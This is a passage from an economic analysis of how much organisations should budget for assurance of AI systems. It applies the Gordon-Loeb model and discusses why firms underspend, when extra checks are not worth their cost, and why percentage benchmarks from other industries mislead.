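The Gordon-Loeb model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the original model's investment levels are generally too low. In some cases, it is rational for the defender to invest as much as the whole potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts. These corrections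 matter for deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in uploaded documents, but not for accidental errors, such as a draft that misreads a date.

In Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, a very vulnerable system can be too expensive to protect. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. If attackers can nearly always fool an AI agent, its owner may do better to remove the agent's access to sensitive records than to buy more filters.

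### Why organisations might spend too little

Optimism is the simplest explanation, but research on IT projects supports it only for rare, very large overruns. The typical project in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data did not exceed its estimate, which suggests that planners were not optimistic about everything. They usually allowed a contingency of no more than 15%, which covers small overruns but not very large ones.

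Mavvrik's 2026 survey offers some evidence of overconfidence. More than half of the companies built around AI applications called their cost governance advanced, but only 3% of them forecast AI costs to within 10%.

Separate budgets for building and running a system can also discourage assurance. Suppose a project manager saves $6,000 by not writing test cases, and the team that runs the system later spends $15,000 on extra checks. The project looks cheaper, but the organisation spends $9,000 more overall. Companies distinguish between the two kinds of spending. McKinsey's *Balancing tech budgets in the AI era* groups 17 global companies by how they divide technology spending between running systems and changing them, and one group spends 66% on running them.

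One analyst's judgement, given without figures, offers some support for the idea that controls cost more when added late. *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) quotes David Menninger of the research firm ISG, who considers adding governance to existing AI systems the biggest governance cost at many companies. To show that separate budgets are to blame, researchers would need to compare companies that budget separately for building and running AI systems with companies where one manager is responsible for both.

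The benefits of prevention are also hard to see, because an incident that never happens doesn't appear in the accounts. If better monitoring halved the yearly chance of a serious error from 10% to 5%, the agency's chance of a year without one would rise from 90% to 95%. Its managers couldn't tell from a few years without a serious error whether the monitoring had worked.

In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) found that firms of every kind had trouble estimating future losses from computer security breaches. They also found that security managers often have little financial training, which puts them at a disadvantage when they compete for money with projects that promise revenue.

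The same researchers studied four companies that had suffered major breaches, including the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and found that they increased security spending significantly and immediately afterwards. The increase alone doesn't show that they had spent too little before. It fits the theory that managers undervalue prevention until something goes wrong, but a firm that discovers it faces more danger than it thought should spend more, even if its earlier budget was sensible given what it knew. The companies may also have overreacted to the breaches.

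Competition can reduce spending on assurance when being first is valuable. Suppose a company would earn an extra $300,000 by releasing its product a month before a rival, while another month of testing would save it $200,000 in expected losses. It makes more money by releasing early. If a rule required both companies to test for the extra month, neither would gain a head start, and the testing would pay for itself.

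Competition can also increase spending on assurance if customers can compare products' reliability. Competition can't fully explain weak assurance, because the Australian Taxation Office has no competitors and still had no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for its 14 recent models.

Harm to outsiders is the clearest reason to expect too little spending by the third definition, because an organisation can underspend in this sense without making a mistake. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no consideration to other people's losses when they decided how much to spend on security. An agency that did the same would spend $216,000 in the earlier example. If the law made it pay half of the outsiders' $2 million loss, the best amount for the agency itself to spend would rise to about $347,000.

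How much organisations underspend on assurance depends on how much harm falls on outsiders and whether checking prevents it. Firms can collectively spend too much on security if the spending only drives attackers from one firm to another. This concern is weaker for ordinary AI errors, because preventing a wrongly refused benefits claim doesn't shift the error to another agency.

### When more assurance isn't worth it

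The right assurance budget can fall when checks get cheaper. If checks cost half as much, the agency's best spend would fall from $216,000 to $174,000, and its expected loss from $316,000 to $224,000. An assurance budget could therefore shrink because tools have improved.

Total spending often rises even when tokens get cheaper. MarketScale reports that token prices fell by more than 99% in roughly two years while companies' AI bills tripled. Rita Sallam, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO Dive that the cost of each completed task is rising because agents' work is becoming more complex. Cheaper tokens would also save the claims agency little, because it spends most of its testing budget on staff.

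Vendors do some assurance work and recover the cost through their prices. If a vendor's safeguards reduced the agency's expected loss from $1 million to $500,000, the best amount for the agency to spend on its own assurance would drop to about $124,000. An auditor who saw only the agency's assurance budget would miss the vendor's share. The agency should reduce its own testing only where the vendor's work replaces it.

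Some checks cost more than the errors they prevent. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the Gordon–Loeb model to AI agents and argue that elaborate review of low-stakes actions is misplaced spending. For example, if an agent files documents in the wrong folder 1% of the time and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the expected loss is five cents per document. A one-minute check at $60 an hour costs $1, or 20 times as much.

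WitnessAI goes further and says that governance bottlenecks are slowing AI projects without reducing risk. It sells AI security products, so it has an interest in portraying existing controls as ineffective. Slater-Robins reports a more moderate view from industry analysts, who consider governance necessary but warn that manual approval can become a bottleneck.

Delaying deployment for more testing costs the agency money even when the tests are useful. If the assistant saves ten minutes on each claim, it saves the agency $1 million a year, or about $83,000 a month. An extra month of testing is therefore worthwhile for the agency only if it prevents losses greater than $83,000 plus the cost of the tests. Claimants might also wait longer for decisions, so a calculation that covers everyone affected should include the harm from delay as well as the harm from errors.

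Rules that require more assurance can do harm if they don't also increase the budget. Gordon and colleagues show that forcing a firm to reallocate a fixed security budget makes it less secure if the budget was already divided in the best way. An agency that had to spend $20,000 on a new compliance report might find the money by re-examining fewer claims.

### Why other industries' percentages are a poor guide

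Security budgets vary too widely to be much help in judging whether organisations budget too little for assurance. In the 2015 interviews, firms spent between 3% and 12% of their IT budgets on security. For an organisation with an IT budget of $10 million, that would be between $300,000 and $1.2 million.

Even a precise average would show only what firms spend, and they may all spend too little. In a survey by the same researchers, the share that firms devoted to security was associated with their size and with whether they had recently suffered a major breach. A firm that matched the average would therefore be basing its budget partly on whether other firms happened to have been breached.

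Setting the assurance budget as a percentage of AI spending also takes no account of what the system does. Suppose two agencies each spend $500,000 a year on AI, one to sort internal mail and the other to help decide disability claims. A 10% rule would give each $50,000 for assurance, even though a sorting mistake delays a letter and a mistake on a claim can leave someone without an income.

Banks' spending on validating their models would be a questionable benchmark for a similar reason. Srivastava notes that US regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of banks' models does not cover generative and agentic AI, so a bank could follow it in full without paying to test a system like the claims assistant.
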